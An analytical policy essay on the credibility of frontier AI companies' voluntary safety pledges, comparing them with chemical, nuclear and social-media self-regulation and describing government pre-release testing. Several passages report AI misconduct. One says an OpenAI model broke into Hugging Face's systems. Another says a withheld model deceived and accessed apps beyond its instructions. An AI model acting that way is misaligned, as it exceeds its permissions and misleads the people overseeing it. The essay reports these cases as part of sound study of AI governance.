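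Microsoft's safety framework, which met the Seoul deadline, covers three dangers: help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, and models that can act on their own for long periods. Microsoft rates the risk that remains after safeguards and may release a model rated low or medium. It promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce. Keeping that promise would be expensive, but Microsoft's own staff assign the rating and its executives make the decision, so an outsider would struggle to tell whether a rating was sound or just suited the company.

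An earlier case shows how an internal check can fail. Microsoft and OpenAI had set up a joint safety board to review powerful models before release. The New York Times reported in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without waiting for the board's review. Microsoft first denied using the model, then confirmed it. The test came before any of the pledges to governments, and the public learned of it only because a former OpenAI employee spoke to a reporter.

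Microsoft is harder to judge than Google because it develops its own models and also owns part of two competitors. It held about 27 per cent of OpenAI after OpenAI restructured in October 2025. The next month it agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which promised to buy $30 billion of computing power from Microsoft. When Microsoft advises governments on regulation, it therefore has a financial interest in how they treat OpenAI and Anthropic as well as its own models.

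The investments also make it easier for Microsoft to keep a promise to pause than it would be for a company with a single product. If Microsoft had to hold back one of its own models, it could still sell OpenAI's and Anthropic's to its cloud customers. A pause would therefore be weaker evidence of its priorities. Microsoft's position may benefit safety, since a large shareholder and supplier can ask questions that the public cannot. Outsiders cannot see whether Microsoft uses that influence to ask for more caution or for faster releases.

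Microsoft says it would put safety ahead of the AI race. Mustafa Suleyman, who joined the company in 2024 to run its AI division, said in December 2025 that it would stop developing a system that might get out of its control. Microsoft has so far done little to back this up. It has published yearly reports on its AI safeguards since 2024 and agreed in May 2026 to give government testers early access to its models, but it did not sign the White House accord that September.

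### OpenAI: regulation and politics

Altman asked the US Senate in May 2023 for an agency that would license the most powerful models and could revoke those licences. A month later, Time published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied in Brussels for a lighter AI Act. OpenAI had argued in 2022 that a general-purpose system such as GPT-3 was not in itself "high-risk", a label that would have brought heavier duties. Altman also said in May 2023 that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the Act, but he withdrew the remark within days.

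These positions conflict less than they seem to. Altman wanted the licence for systems above a high threshold of capability, while OpenAI's objections in Brussels concerned a model already on sale. But the strict licensing rule lay in the future, while the rule OpenAI opposed would soon have applied to the company. We would also expect this pattern from a company that wanted to seem responsible without giving up much.

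Two California bills also tested developers' commitments. In 2024, the legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. OpenAI opposed it, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government and that the bill would drive talent out of the state. Anthropic concluded that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, so a frontier developer did not have to oppose it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. A narrower bill on transparency, SB 53, followed in 2025, and OpenAI urged Newsom to count a company as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or an agreement with federal testers.

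OpenAI backed a California bill on labelling AI-generated content in 2024 and signed the EU code in 2025. But it was already labelling its images when it backed the bill, and its proposal for SB 53 would have let it rely on things it was doing elsewhere. The company seems most comfortable with laws that require little new from it. Duplicate rules do waste effort, so this preference is not bad faith, but it makes OpenAI's support for a law weak evidence that the law will change what the company does.

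OpenAI's executives have also spent heavily on politics. Sam Altman, its chief executive, gave $1 million to President Trump's inauguration fund. In September 2025, Greg Brockman, its president, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a group that supports Trump. Brockman was also among the main backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. The fund advocates a single national approach to AI and has campaigned against Alex Bores, who sponsored a safety law for frontier models in New York.

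These gifts were personal, and Brockman said they reflected support for policies that advance American innovation. They are still costly signals, because few people spend $25 million on a cause they do not want to succeed. It is less clear what they signal, since a donor to a president may want access, lower taxes or protection from a hostile policy. The money for Leading the Future is more obviously connected to AI laws. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million of its own money to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour stronger AI safeguards. Anthropic could also benefit commercially from rules that it already follows.

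### OpenAI: a pause and a withheld model

The best evidence in OpenAI's favour comes from the summer and autumn of 2026. An OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face's systems, and early tests had suggested that the unreleased Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in OpenAI's safety framework. On 7 August, the company said it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as possibly the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its models over cyber risks.

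OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It also isolated its test environments more strictly from the internet and extended its monitoring to training runs it had not previously covered. If staff could not rule out a serious alert within 30 minutes, they were expected to pause the activity.

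OpenAI said that the security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The new monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as what it monitors, for as long as it runs. In Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), experts said that the computing costs of investigating the breach were probably between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was about $13 billion, or $36 million a day, so even the higher estimate is less than half a day's sales. The delay probably hurt OpenAI more, because competitors were still training their own models.

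The pause passes the tests of novelty and sacrifice, and OpenAI did not wait for its rivals, although Altman wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards. But outsiders could not check the pause. A White House official confirmed that OpenAI had told the administration it planned to delay the release, but nobody independent confirmed which training runs had stopped or for how long. OpenAI also had a strong motive to pause besides its promises, since a second break-in could have led to lawsuits and new laws.

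OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing the slowdown. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level and said that the company had significantly strengthened its protections. OpenAI gave businesses access first so that they could repair weaknesses in their software. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) described the company as trying to regain the initiative from its competitors. Twenty-seven days is a short time to secure a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws without human guidance. It may have been enough, but the public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's own account.

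An OpenAI representative told Axios that by late September the company had paused training of its most powerful models and planned to resume only when it was satisfied with its extra safeguards, according to Maria Krylova (2026) in the Russian newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta. At the time, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents of model behavior they considered problematic.

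On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that the model had shown high levels of deception and tended to go beyond its instructions without checking back. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reported that OpenAI had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help.

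Abandoning a nearly finished product is expensive, but here too a careless company might have done the same, because businesses don't want to buy a model that lies to them and opens applications without permission. OpenAI also gave up less than it first seemed, because it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, seven weeks later. The decision would be more convincing evidence of commitment if OpenAI had published in advance how much deception it would tolerate. It confirmed the decision only after the Wall Street Journal had reported it, and the phrase "didn't quite meet the bar" gives outsiders no standard for judging the next model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) does include a section on deception, so readers can at least see what the company tested in the successor.

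### What happens when rivals pull ahead?

A promise to hold back a dangerous model is hardest to keep when a competitor is about to release one. Several companies have rewritten their safety frameworks to account for this situation.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause saying it may adjust its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026), a critical review on an anonymous website, describes this as a licence to lower the bar if a rival ships first. But OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than its rival's. The public announcement is the most useful of these conditions because outsiders could hold OpenAI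 to it, while OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the others.

Suppose OpenAI's filters block 95 per cent of dangerous requests and a rival launches a similar model that blocks 60 per cent. OpenAI could cut its own figure to 80 per cent and still be more protective than the rival. If a third company had the same clause and used OpenAI as its benchmark, it could then lower its figure too. Each step would look modest, but the least careful company would have weakened safeguards across the industry.

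Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped a promise to stop training any model that reached certain thresholds unless the company could be sure the model was safe. An executive told Time that it made no sense to make "unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead", and a board member wrote that the company no longer wanted to tie itself to the mast, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The mast is close to Fearon's image of tied hands, and Anthropic was giving up that kind of constraint.

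Anthropic argues in its policy that if careful companies stop and careless ones continue, the companies with the weakest protections will set the pace and the careful ones will lose the ability to do safety research (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). The argument has some force. If one developer will rush whatever the other does, a developer that stops alone bears all the losses from stopping but prevents only part of the danger. But every competitor can make the same argument, and if they all accept it, none of them will stop.

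The revision loosened the policy in some ways and added to it in others. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, points out that Anthropic lowered none of its existing safeguards. The company turned some planned ones into recommendations for the whole industry, including a security standard meant to withstand most attacks by state hackers. It also added regular risk reports, a list of non-binding safety goals, and a promise to match a competitor's safeguards if they work better and cost about the same. GovAI's first reaction was nonetheless "rather negative".

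The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic believed it had broken its commitments, and that some now gave no weight to any developer's safety promises. If the developer best known for its safety policy can withdraw the central promise, governments have less reason to believe other companies' promises.

| Company | Date of revision | Main change | If a rival is less careful |
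|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 2025 | Added a clause on rivals' releases | May reduce its safeguards, with conditions |
| Anthropic | February 2026 | Dropped its promise to pause alone | Keeps existing safeguards but may continue development |
| Google DeepMind | April 2026 | Added capability levels to track and a higher security standard | No automatic reduction, but Google wants others to adopt the same security |

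Google's revision mostly made its framework stricter. The analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* judges it an improvement overall but finds that the new governance section is thin and that the framework still depends on Google's internal judgement. It also notes that this was the only version Google released without a press announcement. Google shares its competitors' concern about acting alone. It acknowledges that its security measures bring their full benefit only if the rest of the industry adopts them, according to *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a summary by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms.

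Companies' actions later in 2026 only partly matched these texts. Early in the year, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both suggested that no company could slow down by itself without help from regulators. Six weeks after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI, which had reserved the right to adjust to rivals, stopped part of its training while rivals carried on. A company can evidently withstand a short delay on its own, but none of these cases shows that it could withstand stopping for a year.

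### When should a safety policy change?

Companies defend these revisions by pointing out how quickly the field changes. Anthropic (2026) says it learned a good deal about its policy's benefits and shortcomings in two years of using it, and it has long argued that the governance of AI risks should be "iterative". Anthropic does revise the policy often. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July, less than five months after version 3.0, and still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

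The defence is right in principle. The companies wrote their first frameworks before anyone had built the models those frameworks describe, so some of their guesses were bound to be wrong. If a company discovers that its test for biological risk measures only textbook knowledge, it should replace the test, even if its policy names it. OpenAI's monitoring policy also needed to change. Before August 2026, the company concentrated on the training runs it considered riskiest and did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools.

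But a rival's launch, unlike a failed test, gives a company no new evidence about what its own model can do. It may reduce the harm that the company can prevent by waiting, since an attacker could use the rival's model instead. Even then, a second unsafe model can still add to the harm, because it may be cheaper, better at a particular task or easier to trick, and the rival may later withdraw or repair the first one.

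Timing also helps show whether a company changed a rule because it learned something or because the change was convenient. A company that loosens a threshold a year before any model approaches it has probably thought about the threshold itself, while one that does so in the week its new model fails the test is probably trying to protect the launch. The direction of changes matters too, because honest learning should make some rules stricter and others looser. To make such comparisons possible, companies would need to keep old versions of their policies public, mark what they changed and explain why before the next release. An outside reviewer could then judge whether the evidence supported the change. Anthropic has made a start by listing the dates of earlier versions in each new one.

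### Why motives matter less than conduct

A company can sincerely want safe AI and also want to profit from saying so. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, it protected the public from a deceptive model and itself from angry customers. Anthropic's researchers may believe that the world is safer with their company at the frontier, a belief that also justifies building and selling stronger models. People readily believe what suits them, so even knowing exactly what an executive thought would not settle whether a policy was wise.

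A large company also has no single motive. The head of safety who delays a model, the lobbyist who opposes a bill and the president who funds a campaign may each act sincerely, and the company's conduct results from all three. A promise that depends on the good intentions of today's chief executive may be worth little under the next one, or after investors demand faster growth.

Self-interest can make a promise more reliable. If business customers refuse to buy from a developer without outside tests, the developer will keep paying for the tests after its enthusiasm fades. Governments can create the same effect by making a breach visible and expensive. If an independent inspector can confirm from OpenAI's computing cluster records which runs stopped, governments don't need to know whether the company paused in August 2026 from fear, principle or embarrassment.

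The less a government can inspect a company, the more it has to rely on the motives and character of the people there. No inspector will see every training run, and an engineer who notices something strange has to decide whether to report it. A company whose staff care about safety will probably handle such cases better. Outsiders can look for signs that staff care, such as whether the company protects employees who raise concerns, but they cannot verify it the way they can verify that a report exists.

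## Did voluntary pledges change behaviour in other industries?

Chemical manufacturers, nuclear utilities and social media platforms publicly promised to regulate themselves before AI companies did, and researchers have had years to measure the results. Chemical companies that joined their industry's main programme cut pollution no faster than companies that stayed out, although they may have had fewer accidents. The nuclear industry's programme has a much better reputation, but it had the backing of a government regulator.

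### Compliance and the counterfactual

Twelve of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments have published a safety framework. That count does not show what the pledge achieved, because nobody can observe what those companies would have done without it.

The reported results of 33/50, an American pollution programme, overstated its effect. In 1990 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) invited companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33 per cent by 1992 and by 50 per cent by 1995. It ended the programme in 1996 and declared that emissions had halved, but it had counted reductions from 1988, two years before the programme began. *Motivating Without Mandates* (Coglianese and Nash, 2016), a review of voluntary environmental programmes, describes a study which found that companies made most of the reductions before the programme started. Some had apparently joined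 to take credit for work they had already done. Another researcher found no apparent benefit in the chemical industry after leaving out two ozone-depleting chemicals that companies had to phase out by law.

Companies choose whether to join a voluntary programme, so comparing members with non-members can mislead. The programme will look more effective than it is if the cleanest companies join, and less effective than it is if the dirtiest join for the good publicity.

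Researchers can reduce this problem by following both groups over time. Suppose the companies that sign a pledge cut their emissions from 100 tonnes to 80 over five years, while the others go from 60 to 45. The signatories still pollute more, but they have cut 20 tonnes and the others 15, so a researcher would credit the pledge with 5 tonnes. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would have made the same cuts without the pledge. That assumption fails if the signatories had ordered cleaner equipment before they signed. The method also fails if the pledge affects companies that stayed out, for example because campaigners ask why they have not joined.

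### Responsible Care and pollution

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Polls showed that the public blamed the whole chemical industry, not just Union Carbide. The main American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to join.

Members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program agreed to follow six codes with more than 100 management practices, but they set their own targets. The code on pollution required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) points out that a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices. Each member assessed its own progress once a year and sent the results, signed by its chief executive, to the industry association. The association could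 expel members that fell short, but at the time of the study it had never done so.

King and Lenox examined 3,606 factories owned by about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They could do this because American factories above a certain size had to report their toxic releases to the government, whether or not they belonged to the programme. The researchers weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each factory's releases from its size and sector, and scored the factory by how far its actual releases were above or below that prediction.

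Companies with worse scores were more likely to join. Members then improved more slowly than non-members, by 0.045 points a year. The difference was statistically significant but small, given that annual changes had a standard deviation of about 0.4. It was no longer significant when King and Lenox used a stricter method that compared companies with themselves before and after they joined or left, partly because few companies had changed their status. They are therefore cautious about saying that the programme did harm, and more confident that it did not help members improve faster than others.

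A member could still have truthfully reported large cuts, because the whole industry's toxic releases fell by nearly half over the period. Non-members' annual rate of improvement was about 11 percentage points higher after 1990 than before, compared with about 2 points higher for members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have had more effect on the companies outside it, perhaps by drawing attention to them.

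Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, accounted more directly for companies choosing to join by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant being studied. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical facing political pressure over a plant in New Jersey. That pressure might persuade Dow to join, which would bring its Louisiana plant into the programme without directly changing what that plant released. If plants that entered for such reasons became cleaner than similar plants outside the programme, the programme was probably the cause.

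Gamper-Rabindran and Finger studied Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They estimate that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the estimated increase cancelled out almost four years of that decline.

The exact figure is uncertain, because the method assumes that Dow does not pass cleaner technology from one plant to another. The earlier draft also found smaller increases in air pollution per employee, of 7 to 9 per cent, and only in some of its tests. But neither version found that the average member plant became cleaner by joining.

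A programme whose members promise to reduce pollution could end up increasing it. King and Lenox describe how a company might join to escape pressure from campaigners and officials, then make less effort once the pressure eased. Outsiders would find it hard to tell such a company from a careful one, because both belonged to the same programme.

### Responsible Care and accidents

The programme seems to have done better on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that it prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 member plants each year, a cut of 69 per cent, after adjusting for the kinds of company that joined. In the raw figures, member plants had 1.59 serious accidents per 100 plants each year and other plants had 1.12, but members also tended to run more hazardous plants. These figures come from Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's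 slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, and count accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital.

That estimate is probably too high. It implies that members would otherwise have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants, nearly four times the rate at plants outside the programme. For accidents involving leaks, fires, explosions or breaches of rules related to the programme's codes, the same method implies a rate of 6.70 per 100 plants, which is impossible because these are a subset of all accidents. The main results were also significant only at the 10 per cent level, a weak standard. A second method, which matched member plants with similar plants outside, found 0.66 fewer accidents per 100 plants. Compared with the members' actual accident rate, that would be a cut of roughly 30 per cent, which is more believable and still worthwhile.

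Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that companies had more to gain from preventing accidents than from cutting pollution. An accident raises a company's own liability and insurance costs, and managers can prevent many accidents by paying closer attention. Responsible Care encouraged that attention by making chief executives sign safety reports and face their peers at regional meetings. Cutting pollution often required new equipment, and the law did not yet limit some of the chemicals involved.

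### Did outside certification help?

The chemical industry responded to the early research by pointing to its reforms. A representative quoted in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) said a "modernized management system" had replaced the old codes. From 2005, the trade association also required members to be certified by outside auditors, which critics had long wanted.

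Third-party certification had little measurable effect. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) followed 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents.

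One likely reason is that the auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting and reviewing goals but did not require any particular level of emissions, so a company could pass with modest goals. Some members may also have improved before 2005 because they knew certification was coming, which would make its effect harder to detect.

### Other environmental programmes

Responsible Care is one programme in one industry, and others have done somewhat better. *When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective?* (Flankova, Tashman and colleagues, 2024) combined 103 studies of 23 programmes and found that programmes with more rigorous internal rules did more to improve their members' environmental performance. An earlier, smaller meta-analysis by Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides (2008) found that participants on average improved no more than companies that had not joined.

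Even successful programmes usually have small effects. Under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, outside auditors certify facilities. Coglianese and Nash report that in one of the most careful studies of the standard, certified facilities spent only about a week less in breach of regulations than others. Programmes that do not check members' claims can fare much worse. Some participants in an American greenhouse gas registry reported reductions while their total emissions were rising, because they could choose which projects to report.

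Coglianese and Nash conclude that voluntary programmes work best when a government can verify what companies say and could plausibly regulate them. The EPA had announced plans to regulate most of the chemicals on the list before it launched 33/50, its voluntary programme. Companies also made larger cuts in states where environmental groups had more members, perhaps because those states were more likely to pass a law.

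### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. In his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*, the political scientist Joseph Rees judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The title refers to the utilities' dependence on one another, since a disaster at one plant could turn the public against all of them.

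INPO inspects plants itself. Around 2011 it was visiting 66 sites with 104 reactors every 24 months, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. It gives each plant a numerical rating, which the industry's collective insurance company considers when setting the plant's insurance costs. In its first 15 years, INPO also persuaded some utilities to shut plants down or delay opening them until they had fixed specific problems, as World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports. The executives on its board run nuclear utilities, so a manager who ignores an inspection answers to people who would suffer from an accident at the plant.

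The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet", could act if this pressure failed. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice given the commission its assessment of a plant, and that the commission then made its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown.

The evidence for INPO's success is weaker than its reputation suggests, because it comes mainly from a case study. Nearly all the utilities joined at about the same time, so researchers have no group of non-members to compare them with. The government was also tightening its own rules after Three Mile Island, which may explain some of the improvement.

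After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, a US national commission asked whether oil companies could set up a body like the nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The commission noted that an industry's reputation may depend on its "lowest-performing members", according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*. But it recommended self-policing only as a supplement to government oversight.

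### The EU code on hate speech

In May 2016, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed with the European Commission to review most valid reports of illegal hate speech within 24 hours. Civil society groups across the EU checked whether the companies kept this promise by reporting posts for several weeks at a time and recording what the platforms did. In the first round, in late 2016, the platforms assessed 40 per cent of the reports within 24 hours and removed 28 per cent of the reported material. By 2020, they were assessing 90 per cent of reports within 24 hours and removing 71 per cent of the material.

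The platforms clearly got faster, but the code may not have been the reason. In June 2017, Germany passed a law that allowed fines of up to €50 million for platforms that systematically failed to deal with illegal content. The largest platforms had all signed the code, so it is hard to separate its effect from that of the law. More removals were not always an improvement either, since a platform could have raised its figures by deleting lawful posts.

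By 2022, the share of reports that the platforms assessed within 24 hours had dropped to 64 per cent, even though the results were public. In January 2025, the Commission brought a revised code under the Digital Services Act, an EU law that it can enforce with fines.

### The conditions for success and frontier AI

Andrew King later said in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes tend to have clear and impartial checks, often by third parties, and pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation to discipline members. Nuclear companies also share a reputation, which gives them a reason to care about each other's failures. The table compares the three industry programmes with AI companies' pledges on these points.

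| | Responsible Care before 2005 | Nuclear institute | EU hate speech code, 2016–2022 | Frontier AI pledges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | Members assessed themselves | Regular inspections by the institute, with a regulator behind it | Civil society groups tested the platforms | Reviews of published documents; some government testing |
| Sanctions | Expulsion, never used | Peer pressure, insurance costs, referral to the regulator | Bad publicity | Mostly bad publicity |
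| Shared reputation | Strong | Very strong | Moderate | Moderate |
| Threat of law | Moderate | Regulator could close a plant | Strong after 2017 | Varies by country and year |

AI has no equivalent of the toxic-release reports that let King and Lenox compare members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, with non-members. Toxic releases can be compared across years because a pound of arsenic was as toxic in 1996 as in 1987, but a test that was hard for an AI model in 2024 may be trivial for one in 2026. Researchers cannot count the worst AI harms as they counted chemical accidents, but they could measure smaller failures, such as how often attempts to trick a model into giving dangerous answers succeed. Every company would have to use the same test and update it on a fixed schedule.

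AI also changes too quickly for inspections on the nuclear industry's schedule. A reactor changes little in a year, whereas OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra in under three months. The external auditors that six companies agreed to hire under the September 2026 accord might keep up better if they worked inside the companies all year. The chemical industry's experience suggests that they would also need to test the safeguards themselves, since certifying good procedures may change very little.

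A trade association has limited power to punish its members, partly because competition law restricts joint action against a rival. If five AI developers stopped doing business with a sixth because its safeguards were weak, a court might treat them as a cartel. An insurer could avoid some of this difficulty by charging careless developers more, if it had a safety rating it could trust. The nuclear industry's insurer could use the rating from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), but AI developers have no such shared rating.

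A serious accident at one AI company would probably bring stricter rules for all of them, which gives them some reason to watch each other. This would be fairly easy because only a handful of companies are at the frontier. But AI companies compete for customers, whereas American nuclear utilities mostly did not, because regulation limited competition. If OpenAI's model leaks a client's data, the client can move to Anthropic the same week, so a rival's failure can also be good for business. AI developers also have commercial reasons to keep their methods secret, while utilities lost little by sharing theirs.

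King and Lenox point out that relying on reputation has another weakness, because an industry association can improve the industry's image without fixing the problem that damaged it. The chemical industry created Responsible Care to repair its public image. An AI company concerned mainly with how the public sees it may similarly put more effort into publishing a safety framework than into securing its model weights, because few outsiders can see how well the weights are protected.

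The companies that signed the White House commitments in 2023 had reason to expect legislation if they broke them. That threat weakened in the United States after Trump took office in January 2025, but it grew in Europe as the AI Act's duties took effect. A developer that sells in both markets may keep its White House commitments because of the AI Act. Researchers would then struggle to tell how much of its conduct was due to the commitments, as they did with social media platforms after Germany passed its law on online hate speech.

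AI pledges are also much harder to study than chemical ones. King and Lenox studied about 1,500 companies, yet their main model explained less than 7 per cent of the variation in how fast they improved. No statistical method will detect a small effect among six or sixteen AI companies, so researchers will have to rely on internal records and case studies like Rees's study of nuclear power.

The difference between accidents and pollution may help predict which AI promises will change behaviour. A developer could face lawsuits and lose customers if its model broke into other companies' systems, so even a weak pledge to prevent this might draw managers' attention to the problem. It has less to gain from expensive safeguards against harms that would fall mostly on other people, such as a biological attack by someone using its model. A promise to prevent those harms is more likely to need inspections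 and penalties.

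## What does routine cooperation with government testers achieve?

Government testing institutes in Britain and the United States examine new AI models for dangerous abilities, often before release. Each company decides whether to allow this testing. The British institute had tested more than 30 models by December 2025, according to the AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its American counterpart, CAISI, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a notice from NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI.

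### How a test works

The process starts with an agreement, which is usually a statement of intentions. The British science ministry's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), for example, describes the partnership as a "shared intent" to collaborate. CAISI's agreements cover tests before and after release, joint research and work in classified facilities. NIST's notice gives no deadline for a company to hand over a model.

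The company then gives the testers access to the model, and what they can learn depends on the kind of access. If the model refuses every request for help with a cyberattack, a tester who sees only the refusals can't tell whether it lacks the ability or its safeguards are blocking it. A criminal who got around the refusals would then find out before the tester did. Developers therefore often give CAISI a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, so that CAISI can measure the underlying ability. Testers also need the version that customers will use, so that they can test its safeguards by attacking them.

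Britain's AI Security Institute described its methods in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024. It starts with automated tests, which need few resources and cover many subjects, and moves to slower tests if the results are worrying.

| Stage | What the testers do | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Set automated questions and tasks, graded mostly by software | A few days; one to two weeks with checks and a report |
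| Standard | Adapt the tests to the model, develop new attacks on its safeguards, and bring in some experts | One to two weeks |
| Elevated | Have experts probe the model at length; sometimes compare people working with and without it | Several weeks |

In one common kind of automated task, the model acts as an agent and uses software tools to find a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. Scoring is automatic because the model either finds the flag or doesn't. The slowest studies resemble medical trials. One group attempts a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task with the model's help, another attempts it with only ordinary tools such as internet search, and the testers compare the results. Such a study can show whether a model would help a real attacker, which a score on a set of questions can't do by itself.

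The testers report their findings to the company, which may repair its safeguards and ask them to test again. The institute says it has shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. It publishes some of them, including evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which it carried out jointly with its American counterpart in late 2024.

The company decides whether to release the model. The institute does not claim to certify models as safe, because it considers the science too young for that. A good result means the testers, with the methods and time they had, did not find a serious problem.

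### From Bletchley to CAISI

The Bletchley testing plan of November 2023 involved ten countries and the EU, according to Out-Law News' *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit*, but it left the practical details open. Companies wanted to know how long the tests would take and what the testers would do with the results.

The British institute reported in February 2024 that it had begun testing models before release. But that April, Politico reported that most of the leading developers, including OpenAI and Meta, had not given the institute their latest models in advance. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that such testing was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. Two months later, Anthropic gave the institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it.

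The US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Britain had replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its own institute's name that February. MeriTalk reported that CAISI also renegotiated the two agreements to reflect the new administration's priorities. NIST now lists the state of international AI competition among the things that testing should help the government understand.

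The testing continued after Biden's executive order on AI ended. Trump's officials kept the institute, now called CAISI, along with its agreements and its access to unreleased models. They disliked the idea of AI safety regulation but evidently still wanted to know what the models could do. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), an American law firm, describes CAISI's current work as continuing a process that began under Biden, with a focus on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons.

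In May 2026, CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The table shows which companies appear in the two institutes' official announcements. The British column draws on the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, a dated list of its publications.

| Company | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Agreement, August 2024, later renegotiated | Tests before release; work on safeguards, 2025 |
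| OpenAI | Agreement, August 2024, later renegotiated | Tests before release; work on safeguards, 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Agreement, May 2026 | Model testing; research partnership, December 2025 |
| Microsoft | Agreement, May 2026 | Partnership, May 2026 |
| xAI | Agreement, May 2026 | None listed |

Meta and Amazon both joined the Bletchley plan but are missing from the table. Either may still have shared a model with officials, since companies can do so without a public agreement.

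### The thirty-day framework

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), that told officials to design a more formal system within 60 days. The order creates a category, "covered frontier model", based on a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence service, uses classified tests to decide which models qualify.

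Under the order, developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run power grids or banks. The public would get the model later still, though news reports often describe the 30 days as a month before public release. The order also rules out using any of this to create a compulsory licence.

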